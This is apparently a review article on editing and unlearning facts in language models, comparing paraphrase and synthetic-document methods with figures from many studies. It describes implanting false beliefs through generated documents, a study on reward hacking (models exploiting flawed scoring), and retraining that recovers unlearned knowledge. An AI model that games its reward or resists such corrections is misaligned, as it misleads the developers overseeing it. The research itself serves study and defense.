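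Training on unrelated facts seems to refresh the model's existing knowledge, but it may also work in another way. Another of the paper's examples is "Haines Borough is within Nevada", when it is actually in Alaska. At least some of the statements are therefore false, and training on those can't preserve what the model knew. They may still help by forcing the model to keep different subjects apart.

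The ZsRE locality figures need careful interpretation for a similar reason. With unrelated facts, locality reached 35.6 per cent, while the unedited model scored 27.0. Preserving what the model already knew can't raise its score, so the extra 8.6 points must reflect something it learned, most likely how to answer this dataset's questions. On CounterFact, the unedited model scored 83.5, so even the best version in the table lost more than 11 points.

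It also matters which facts the engineer adds. When Gangadhar and Stratos made one edit at a time in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, they found that the 15 facts most similar to the edit worked better than random ones. For the museum's new address, these would include the addresses of other museums. The added facts made almost no difference to an editing method that is already given the subject of the edit and can leave prompts about other subjects alone. Its locality rose only from 79.0 to 79.4 per cent.

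In *Better Call SAUL* (October 2024), Wang, Lange and colleagues joined each edit to a random fact in a single training text. The model has to predict the new answer and then continue with an unrelated sentence, which is meant to stop it from repeating the answer over and over. They also measured how much each kind of added example contributes to ordinary training, reporting the results as combined scores.

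| Added examples | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 58.8 |
| Paraphrases | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| Unrelated facts | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 64.2 |

Unrelated facts produced nearly all of the improvement on CounterFact but none on ZsRE, where the improvement came from the random openings. Once each edit was joined to an unrelated fact, adding the openings changed the combined score by less than a point on either dataset.

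A language model can also write the examples that protect unedited knowledge. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) generated questions about facts that an edit should leave alone, and paired each true answer with a fictional one for the model to reject. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the edits alone damaged its unedited knowledge, and training it on the generated facts alone left it poor at the edits. Training on both balanced the two goals and improved accuracy by about 12 per cent on the trained edits and 1 per cent on the test edits, so in this case the protective examples did not weaken the edits.

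### Paraphrases or varied documents?

All these experiments edit facts that fit into one sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method for implanting larger claims, synthetic document finetuning. To make a model believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the method works as follows:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
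2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents, write them, and revise them.
3. Train the target model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also used persuasive instructions in the prompt and AlphaEdit, which calculates a direct change to chosen weights.

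Besides rewordings, the tests included tasks such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. AlphaEdit's changes mostly failed to carry over to such tasks. The document-trained models usually acted on the implanted fact, except when it was wildly implausible. They also mostly kept to it when told that someone had just trained them on something false, or when a second model argued against it for four turns. Models given the fact only in their prompt often gave it up.

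In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues held the training set at 40,000 texts and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the low end, every text was a paraphrase of the original description. These paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but greater variety helped a great deal on questions about its consequences.

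That result fits the argument from shared gradients. Paraphrases all state the fact, so training on them should mainly affect how the model responds when someone asks for it. Texts that use the fact for different purposes, such as a recipe, a safety manual and an equipment catalogue, are more likely to change the weights involved in those uses. Paraphrases are probably enough when a visitor asks for the museum's address in unusual words, but the training set may need a page of directions to cover a question about which tram to take.

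When Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many rewrites of each claim, its results did not improve consistently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Because it links a short subject to a short answer, they had to cut each description into single sentences, which lost much of the context. AlphaEdit's changes also carried over less well to an unfamiliar task as the number of edits grew. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), its score on changing the sentiment a model expresses fell from 76 per cent after 1,000 edits to 53 per cent after 10,000.

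### How much generated text does an edit need?

Implanting a fact typically began to work with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could repeat a smaller set of documents several times without weakening the result. But for one implausible fact, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered the rate at which the model's answers endorsed it from 80 to 50 per cent. Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

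The documents worked better when they agreed with the original description and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known institutions made no difference.

Training on the documents alone also caused a locality problem. One model learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and then brought up the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in an equal number of web pages reduced this, much as unrelated facts did for Gangadhar and Stratos. Putting a short marker at the start of every generated document and excluding it from the loss helped further, so that the model learned to associate the topic with the marker instead of bringing it up everywhere.

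Other work disagrees about the value of plain paraphrases. *KItCAT* (2026), which trains models on documents with parts of the input corrupted, found that accuracy kept improving as it added generated paraphrases, and that corruption and paraphrases worked best together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes earlier models that did not improve consistently when trained on paraphrased Wikipedia articles. *EvoEdit* (2025) avoids paraphrases because of their cost and limited variety, and instead adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. KItCAT's results suggest that noise and paraphrases are better used together.

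Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that the number of different facts can matter more than the number of documents about each. They trained Qwen3-8B on generated documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. In a separate test with 40 training facts, the rate was 21 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500.

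Like KnowledgeEditor, this model was trained on many facts and then worked on facts it hadn't seen. But the new fact has to stay in the prompt, so the method doesn't edit the fact stored in the weights. Challenges also overturned the model's belief in the new fact more easily than they did in models trained on documents about one fact.

Even a large and varied set of documents can fail to change a model's behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving in other ways, but they did not. This is harder than implanting a fact such as an oven temperature, because the model has to apply an attitude to its own conduct. Slocum and colleagues had named such beliefs as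 an open problem.

### From putting a fact in to taking one out

The editing results carry over to unlearning most directly when a developer removes a fact by training the model to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treated removal in this way, as an edit whose new answer is "I don't know". They measured how much of the right answer's wording still appeared in Llama 2 7B's output, on a scale from 0 to 1:

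| Knowledge and method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| From pretraining, AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| From pretraining, gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| From later finetuning, AlphaEdit | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| From later finetuning, gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.80 |

AlphaEdit beat gradient difference on general knowledge from pretraining. On invented contracts that the model had learned in finetuning, AlphaEdit removed the target but also most of what it should have kept. TOFU's invented authors are also learned in finetuning, so an editing method's results on TOFU may not show how it would treat facts from pretraining.

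Li and colleagues also used generated text for the answers. For each question, they had the model write a refusal that mentioned the question's subject, instead of using a stock phrase chosen at random. This can make the model refuse more reliably when someone rephrases the question, even though the training set contains no rephrased questions.

An edit trains the model to give the same new address for every wording of the museum question, so twenty paraphrases all reinforce one answer. Other methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, have no new answer to train towards. They only make the old answer less probable, and what replaces it can differ from one paraphrase to the next. Training on paraphrases should still help these methods, because the old answer is the same for every wording, but the editing experiments don't measure this.

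The scoring differs too, because CounterFact counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit replaces Tomas Verlind's real diagnosis, epilepsy, with asthma, and the model then gives "asthma" a probability of 40 per cent and "epilepsy" 30 per cent. CounterFact counts this as a success, but anyone who asks a few times will probably see the real diagnosis. A generalisation score of 93.6 per cent also means that the old answer is still more probable for about one rewording in sixteen. That may be good enough for a museum's address, but removing a medical secret fails if even one wording reveals it.

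A model can also retain the old fact after a new one is implanted. The model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube force used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues looked for similar traces inside a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and tested it on subjects left out of the classifier's training. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff.

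They caution that a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact, because the classifier can pick up on quirks of the generated documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats part of the earlier work on this method, argues that measurement is the main difficulty because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that can be checked. Unlearning raises a narrower and somewhat easier question, which is whether anyone can still recover the old answer.

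Developers can use generated documents for removal by replacing true information with plausible falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger mention that researchers have already tried this with dangerous knowledge. Its success probably depends on what the model already knew. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability that the unedited model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply the model would adopt it. A false diagnosis for Verlind, an obscure baker, should be easy to implant because it contradicts perhaps one newspaper article, while false biology contradicts thousands of papers that support one another. But after the false diagnosis is implanted, the model hides Verlind's real illness only by falsely saying he has asthma.

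## Does paraphrasing the forget set improve unlearning?

Adding generated paraphrases to the forget set usually improves unlearning slightly, but the gains are smaller and less consistent than for editing. They depend on the unlearning method and on how the model first learned the fact. When the model learned it from paragraphs that also contain facts it should keep, unlearning with three wordings works hardly better than with one.

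### One new wording or three

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, ran the most direct test, because they controlled both how a model first learned a fact and how it was later unlearned. Their main dataset, Eval-DU+, contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who Reid Perry's father is. They also used TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and had GPT-4o paraphrase both datasets.

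They made three versions of each model. One version learned each fact from a single sentence, another learned it from three wordings of the sentence, and another learned it from paragraphs that summarise everything about one person. They then unlearned 100 randomly chosen facts, or in TOFU everything about two authors, with one of these forget sets:

- the exact text that the model had learned from;
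- one new wording of each fact;
- three new wordings of each fact.

The main test used other wordings that the model had not seen while learning the facts or unlearning them. On Eval-DU+, the score is the probability the model assigns to the last key word of a sentence, such as "father" at the end of a sentence about Richard and Reid Perry.

Wu and colleagues tried two unlearning methods, both without a retain set. One was gradient ascent. The other, the task vector method, begins by strengthening the model's memory of the target:

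1. Copy the model and train the copy on the forget set in the ordinary way until it has memorised the set.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is the task vector, and it points towards a stronger memory of the target.
3. Move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{memorised}} - \theta)$$

The constant α sets the removal strength. A larger α removes more of the target but also damages other knowledge, just as more steps of gradient ascent do. Comparing forget sets at a single α would therefore be unreliable, since one set might look better only because it changed the model more.

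Wu and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure they call Norm-AUC. They run each method at many strengths and record how much of the target knowledge and the retained knowledge is left each time, as a share of the original. They plot the retained share against the target share and take the area under the curve. The area is 1 if the target knowledge is removed before any retained knowledge is lost, and 0.5 if both are lost at the same rate. If the curve were a straight line, a score of 0.62 would mean that the model has 24 per cent of its retained knowledge left when the target knowledge is gone, and a score of 0.72 would mean that it has 44 per cent left.

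The table shows how Norm-AUC changed when Wu and colleagues used three new wordings instead of one.

| Model and dataset | Gradient ascent, fact learned from one wording | Gradient ascent, learned from three | Task vector, learned from one | Task vector, learned from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, Eval-DU+ | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
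| Gemma 2 2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.65 |

The average gain is about 0.01 for gradient ascent and 0.05 for task vectors. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 probably mean little, because the figures have no error margins and the task-vector curves for Eval-DU+ use only six values of α. On this evidence, paraphrasing barely helped gradient ascent but did help task vectors on all three Eval-DU+ models.

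Task vectors may benefit more because their training step resembles an edit. The copy of the model learns to give the answer, so all three wordings reinforce the same answer. The vector should then contain more of the fact and less of any one sentence, so subtracting it removes more of the fact. Some of the advantage of task vectors may also come from longer training. The copy went through its forget set 20 times whether the set held one wording per fact or three, so the larger set gave it three times as much training, while gradient ascent ran for at most 75 steps with either set.

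The TOFU rows provide little evidence either way because there was hardly any knowledge to remove on the test wordings. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned each TOFU fact from one wording gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 for that wording but only 0.12 for an unseen one. On Eval-DU+, the same model started at 0.47.

### The original sentence or a new one

Gradient ascent can work much better on the exact wording in the forget set than on other wordings. When Wu and colleagues used it on TOFU to unlearn the exact questions and answers the model had learned, Norm-AUC was 0.90 on those same questions and answers but only 0.65 on unseen wordings. With one new wording in the forget set, the two figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The advantage of using the exact text therefore shrank from 0.27 on the original wording to 0.06 on unseen wordings.

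For models that had learned each fact from one sentence, unlearning with a single new sentence worked slightly better on unseen wordings than unlearning with the original sentence in six of eight comparisons. This is useful when the original is unavailable. If the newspaper has taken its article about Tomas Verlind offline, a developer can write a new sentence that states his diagnosis and unlearn with that, probably with little loss.

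### Facts learned in company

A newspaper article about Verlind would probably mention his apprenticeship, his bakery and his diagnosis together, but he wants the company to remove only the diagnosis. The models trained on paragraphs test this case. A typical paragraph gives Richard Perry's birth year, home state, job, wife and four sons in two sentences, and perhaps one of those facts is in the forget set.

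Unlearning worked badly on Eval-DU+. Norm-AUC with three new wordings was between 0.45 and 0.56, so the retained facts faded about as fast as the targets and sometimes faster. Using three wordings instead of one changed the score by −0.02 to +0.04. These models knew the facts about as well as the models that had learned them from single sentences, so weaker knowledge doesn't explain the poor unlearning.

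Wu and colleagues suspected that the mixture of target and retained facts was the cause, and they tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the 100 scattered targets with all 102 facts about 12 people, so that each paragraph contained either only targets or only facts to keep. Norm-AUC rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13. Second, they kept the scattered targets but rewrote each paragraph with one fact per sentence, which raised Norm-AUC by 0.09 to 0.14. Three wordings then beat one again for task vectors, by 0.02 to 0.05, but not for gradient ascent.

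Paraphrases of the target can't do much about this problem, because every paraphrase of Verlind's diagnosis still mentions Verlind and may disturb other facts the model learned about him from the same sentence. Examples of what the model should keep should help more. Neither method here used a retain set, so the scores may overstate how hard the problem is for methods that do.

### Paraphrases at learning time

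Wu and colleagues also found that a fact is easier to unlearn if the model originally learned it from several wordings. By their count, models that had learned from three wordings matched or outperformed single-wording models in 44 of 48 comparisons on unseen wordings and 39 of 48 on learned wordings.

Wu and colleagues got the 48 comparisons by scoring 24 pairs of runs twice, once with Norm-AUC and once with an area that isn't adjusted for how much the model knew at the start. The unadjusted area tends to favour the models taught from three wordings, because they knew the facts better. On unseen Eval-DU+ wordings, Llama 2 gave the right answer a probability of 0.68 after learning from three wordings and 0.47 after learning from one. On unseen wordings, all the exceptions are in the Norm-AUC scores, where the models taught from three wordings did at least as well in roughly four out of five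 pairs. The effect is real, but less consistent than it looks when all 48 comparisons are counted together.

This seems to conflict with Paul and colleagues' finding that removing scientific claims tended to carry over better for papers with fewer citations, whose claims probably appear in fewer texts. But the experiments differ in more than how often the information is repeated. Three plain sentences about Reid Perry's father all state one isolated fact, while a widely cited claim appears alongside evidence, applications and related claims from which a model can reconstruct it.

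Wu and colleagues recommend that developers add paraphrases to their training data and write likely unlearning targets as separate sentences. They admit that this seems paradoxical, because a developer who knows in advance what to remove could leave it out, but they answer that preferences emerge later. For example, some celebrities may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages, while others may want it to keep them. The advice doesn't help with models that companies have already trained. All these experiments also concern facts learned in finetuning.

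### Rewording each TOFU answer

BiForget, a system by Xu and colleagues, generates forget sets. It can generate one for a whole subject, but for single statements it adds the model's own rewordings to the originals. It is meant to stop when new rewordings no longer make the set more varied, which on TOFU often happens after one round. The finished set then has about one rewording per statement.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the larger set raised TOFU's forget quality for every method and every number of authors:

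| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

Gains in all fifteen comparisons are good evidence that the rewordings help. The size of the benefit is much harder to judge because forget quality is a p-value, which doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten. It comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the unlearned model's scores and the retrained reference's scores. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the two models behaved alike.

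Two TOFU authors have only 40 questions between them. With 40 scores from each model, a largest gap of nine questions gives a p-value of about 0.27, and a gap of eight gives about 0.40. NPO's rise from 0.27 to 0.33 is therefore smaller than the change a single question makes. Both values are also well above 0.05, so NPO had already passed by the benchmark's standard.

OBLIVIATE's rise from 0.08 to 0.92 is a larger change, equivalent to the gap shrinking from 11 or 12 questions to about five. OBLIVIATE is an earlier method, and all four of its authors also worked on BiForget. That doesn't make the result wrong, but they probably know better than others how to get good results from it. The gain is also not typical. The next largest gain when forgetting two authors is 0.13, and OBLIVIATE gained only 0.01 with 20 authors, where it already scored 0.81 without any rewordings. Its much lower score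 with the original statements on two authors than on 20 is odd, and may mean that its forget quality is unstable.

More direct measures suggest that OBLIVIATE had left little for the rewordings to remove. Xu and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the target text and knowledge the models still produced. For two authors, OBLIVIATE scored 0.00 and 0.02 with the original statements and 0.00 on both with the rewordings added. The model had already stopped giving the answers, so the jump in forget quality mostly reflects a closer match to the reference model's probabilities. For NPO, the same scores fell from 0.17 to 0.12 and from 0.19 to 0.14. These reductions are modest but easier to interpret than the change in NPO's p-value.

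The rewordings reduced general ability little, if at all. With two authors to unlearn, no method's utility score changed by more than 0.02. But a model with a p-value above 0.05 can still be unusable. With ten authors, gradient ascent passed that threshold only when the rewordings were added, with a p-value of 0.07. Its utility was then 0.12, up from zero without them, compared with 0.50 after unlearning two authors.

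These results don't show that removal carries over better to new questions, because TOFU rewords only the answers when it calculates forget quality. They also don't separate the effect of new wordings from the effect of doubling the forget set. If the model went through each set the same number of times, it trained for about twice as long on the larger one. A comparison with a set that contains every original statement twice would separate the two effects.

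### When generated text replaces the original

If new wordings themselves improve unlearning, replacing the original text with a paraphrase might also help, or at least do no harm. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well unlearning works when a developer has only imperfect copies of the target text. In one test, the same model that would undergo unlearning first rewrote every passage in the forget set, and the researchers then used only the rewritten passages for unlearning.

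For RMU on WMDP, paraphrasing made almost no difference. The score on the biology questions fell from 64 per cent before unlearning to 32 per cent with the original passages and 31 per cent with the rewritten ones. The general knowledge score was 57 per cent in both cases. The two unlearned models also mostly failed on the same questions, with an overlap of more than 93 per cent. This may mean that unlearning removed the same knowledge with both sets, but two damaged models could also share errors if they default to the same option when they can't answer a question.

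Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the words that survive rewriting. They asked a language model to mark the words in each passage that matter most for biosecurity, such as the names of diseases and gene-delivery techniques. In their example, about 94 per cent of these words remained after rewriting. Unlearning with only the marked words worked about as well as unlearning with the full text, and so did unlearning with 30 per cent of each passage hidden at random. RMU acts on the activations a passage produces, which may depend more on the presence of technical terms than on their arrangement.

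This result is compatible with the gains from added paraphrases, because the experiment replaced the original passages instead of adding to them. Each passage still appears in only one wording, so the forget set is no more varied. On WMDP, rewriting scientific prose in another scientific style also doesn't make it more like the multiple-choice questions used for evaluation.

The other benchmark in the same paper shows a cost that Wang and colleagues play down. They used NPO to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model that could reproduce them almost perfectly:

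| Forget set | Reproduces the novels | Answers questions about them | Detection score (0 is best) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original text | 0.0 | 1.2 | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| Rewritten text | 0.1 | 0.0 | −53.4 | 50.7 |

Unlearning with the rewritten passages stopped the model from reproducing the original wording, even though that wording wasn't in the unlearning data. But retained knowledge fell by about 16 points instead of 10, a loss of utility that Wang and colleagues describe as minimal. The detection score hardly changed with the rewritten text. Detection depends on how the model treats the exact passages, so it makes sense to include them when the goal is to remove traces of a copyrighted book.

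Generated text can also carry a watermark, a hidden pattern of word choices that identifies it as machine-written. Light watermarks made no difference to unlearning. The strongest version of one watermark turned the passages into broken English, and the biology score after RMU was 38 per cent instead of 32. A developer who buys paraphrases from a commercial model probably needs to worry more about their quality than about the watermark.

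In a different kind of method, a paraphrased forget set worked worse than the original. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the weights alone and change the activations each time someone asks a question:

1. Before use, sort the forget set into groups by topic and average the model's activations on each group at one layer. This gives a direction for each topic.
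2. Remove from each direction the part that it shares with the average for the retain set.
3. When a question arrives, compare it with the topics, using a separate small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers.
4. If the question is similar enough to a topic, push the activations away from that topic's direction while keeping their length the same. Otherwise, leave them alone.

Turani and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with two TOFU authors. Paraphrasing the questions made no visible difference at any strength. But when they calculated the directions from a paraphrased copy of the forget set, the method removed less at the same strength, for both original and paraphrased questions.

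The asymmetry comes from the design. The small model that compares questions with topics had already been trained by others on paraphrases and gives them similar numbers, which makes the method robust to new wordings. The directions, however, have to match what the large model learned, and it had learned the original answers word for word. Memorised text probably produces a stronger signal than text that only means the same. Here too, the paraphrases replaced the originals, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the directions came from both.

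### Pulling paraphrases together inside the model

Most of these experiments apply the usual forget loss to more sentences, but other methods use the generated text differently. *ReLearn* (2025), for example, trains the model on generated replacement answers, which makes unlearning more like editing.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, use paraphrases to change how the model represents a question. They had Llama 3.1 8B write five rewordings of each forget-set question in advance. During unlearning, they average the activations for each text, usually at the last layer, and add this term to the loss of an existing unlearning method:

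$$-2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(z_f, z_f^{+}) - s(z_f, z_r)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $z_f$ is the average for a forget-set question, $z_f^{+}$ the average for its paraphrase and $z_r$ the average for a retain-set text. The similarity s is highest when two averages point in the same direction. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls when the question becomes more similar to its paraphrase or less similar to the retain-set text. Tang and Khanna show that one small step on $z_f$ moves it along $z_f^{+} - z_r$, towards the paraphrase and away from the retain-set text.

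For Verlind, this would mean that "What did the Ravnsholt doctors tell the baker?" and "Which illness does Tomas Verlind have?" produce similar activations, while a question about his opening hours produces different ones. Applying the ordinary forget loss to one wording should then affect the other too, with less damage to the model's knowledge of his opening hours. The mixed paragraphs in Wu and colleagues' experiments prevented something close to this.

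Tang and Khanna added the term to five unlearning methods, and it improved their combined score for forgetting and retained ability in all 25 pairings of method and benchmark. The best results came with SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original model. SimNPO's combined score rose from 0.774 to 0.813 on TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama, and from 0.461 to 0.572 on a benchmark of news articles. The term made training on TOFU 34 to 49 per cent slower.

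Other measures from the same runs are less encouraging. SimNPO's forget quality on TOFU rose from about 0.000004 to 0.002, a large relative improvement but still far below 0.05. The detection score went from −49 to +55, and a positive score means the model suppresses the target too strongly. On the news articles, the score went from −91 to +89. A smaller Llama did much better, moving from −62 to −4.

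Tang and Khanna also tested the new term without the forget loss. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama only to keep its retained knowledge and separate the two sets of activations, then ran SimNPO as usual. The combined score was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total number of passes through the data, so separating the activations first made unlearning easier. In a different test, they used the term during unlearning, as in their main experiments, and then trained the unlearned models on part of the forget set. The term slowed the return of the removed answers for SimNPO and gradient difference, but not for NPO, whose answers hardly returned even without it.

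It is unclear how much of this comes from the paraphrases. The method can run without them, by passing the same question through the model twice and switching off different random parts of its activations each time. Most of the effect may come from the push away from the retain set. The combined score was almost the same with one retain-set text to compare against (0.803) as with 32 (0.807).

### Speech and pictures instead of new words

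*Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) converts each training question into speech and into an image of printed text, without changing the wording. The model trains on all three versions, with the same target answer and loss function for each. An adaptive variant gives more weight to whichever version currently has the highest loss. After training, the model can go back to accepting only text.

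The experiments tested this approach on question answering, unlearning and editing, and compared it with adding one generated paraphrase per question. All of them used the same model, so the results show how differently a paraphrase can affect editing and unlearning. All scores are percentages, and the unlearning runs used SimNPO on ten TOFU authors.

| Training examples | Edits that hold under new wordings | Forget quality | Utility after unlearning |
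|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 61.8 | 13.8 | 61.5 |
| With one paraphrase | 86.7 | 13.8 | 65.1 |
| With speech and pictures, adaptive | 87.0 | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| With all three, adaptive | 96.3 | 8.8 | 67.0 |

Adding one paraphrase per question raised the editing score by 25 points. It didn't change forget quality, but it helped the model keep more of its other abilities. This fits the small gains that Wu and colleagues found for gradient ascent. Like SimNPO, gradient ascent doesn't teach the model a new answer that paraphrases could reinforce.

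Speech and pictures seem to do far better, but forget quality is again a p-value, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues themselves call the gains "absurdly large" for that reason. With 200 questions about ten authors, a rise from 13.8 to 54.5 per cent means the largest gap between the unlearned model and the reference shrank from about 23 questions to about 16. The three adaptive runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Combining speech and pictures with the paraphrases gave the lowest forget quality in the table, which is hard to explain if every added version helps.

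The gain was much smaller in models that normally accept only text. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attached speech and image encoders to four such models only during training. Average forget quality rose by 4.3 points, mostly because of one model, and another didn't improve. The average gain for editing on these models was 23 points.

Their theory helps explain when an added version should matter. They split the gradient for each version m of a question into a part that belongs to the fact and a part that belongs to the wording or medium:

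$$u_m = a + e_m$$

Suppose training changes the model's score for the right answer by the same amount on every version. To a first approximation, the share of that change that carries over to a new wording is

$$\nu = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}$$

where ρ is how much of the original wording's own part $e$ reappears in the new one. Π measures how hard it is to get the result through the wording parts alone, and it can only grow or stay the same as versions are added. Kulshreshtha and colleagues derive this for training that makes an answer more probable, but the same algebra works in the other direction.

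As a simple case, suppose that the wording parts are as strong as the fact part and that any two of them overlap by a fraction c. For k versions, Π is then k/(1 + (k − 1)c). If the wording of a new question has nothing in common with the original, so that ρ is zero, one training version carries half of the effect over to it. Three versions with no overlap carry over 75 per cent. With an overlap of 0.8, three versions carry over only 54 per cent, and twenty carry over 55 per cent.

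Twenty near-identical paraphrases of Verlind's diagnosis would therefore help little with a question that looks very different, such as a multiple-choice item or a request to spell the illness letter by letter. For a question that resembles the original, ρ is high and a single sentence works quite well. Paraphrases should help most when they differ from one another as much as the questions people will ask. BiForget's rewordings probably don't vary that much, since Xu and colleagues attribute the rewordings' quick convergence to minor changes such as synonyms.

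Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested the assumption that a question and its rewording share part of their gradient, using a model partway through training on question answering. The two gradients had an average similarity of 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For questions about different facts, the average was 0.01. Rewordings therefore do share part of their gradient, but most of each gradient was specific to the wording or medium.

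## Do forgotten facts stay gone when the model is trained further?

Facts that a model has unlearned often come back when someone trains it further, even on text that doesn't contain them. In experiments with facts about invented authors, rewording the forget set's questions before unlearning prevented this. It is less clear whether rewording would work for facts that appear in more varied sentences, or against further training on text that resembles the new wordings.

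### Relearning as a test of removal

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn Tomas Verlind's diagnosis, and a clinic then trains the model on its own letters, none of which mention him. If the model starts naming his illness again, the information must have stayed in the weights, because the letters didn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues called this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). When they trained an unlearned model on general wiki information about Harry Potter, it reproduced text from the novels word for word.

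This reasoning holds only if the new text doesn't help with the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore chose facts that nobody can work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They then retrained and tested the original model the same way and divided the unlearned model's score by the original model's.

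For facts from pretraining, further training brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of the original model's, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. The test was multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that. If the original model scored 80 per cent, recovering 88 per cent of that score would mean that a little over 80 per cent of its knowledge above the level of guessing had survived.

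Facts learned in finetuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger finetuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to remove them with unlearning. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31 per cent after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the information about them. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on finetuned facts, such as those in TOFU, can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

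Further training can also teach a model to guess. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. A rise in TOFU scores after further training is therefore weak evidence of leftover knowledge unless a retrained reference model goes through the same training.

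Whether accuracy recovers also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, accuracy returned to its original level if they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not if they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

### Same topic or same wording?

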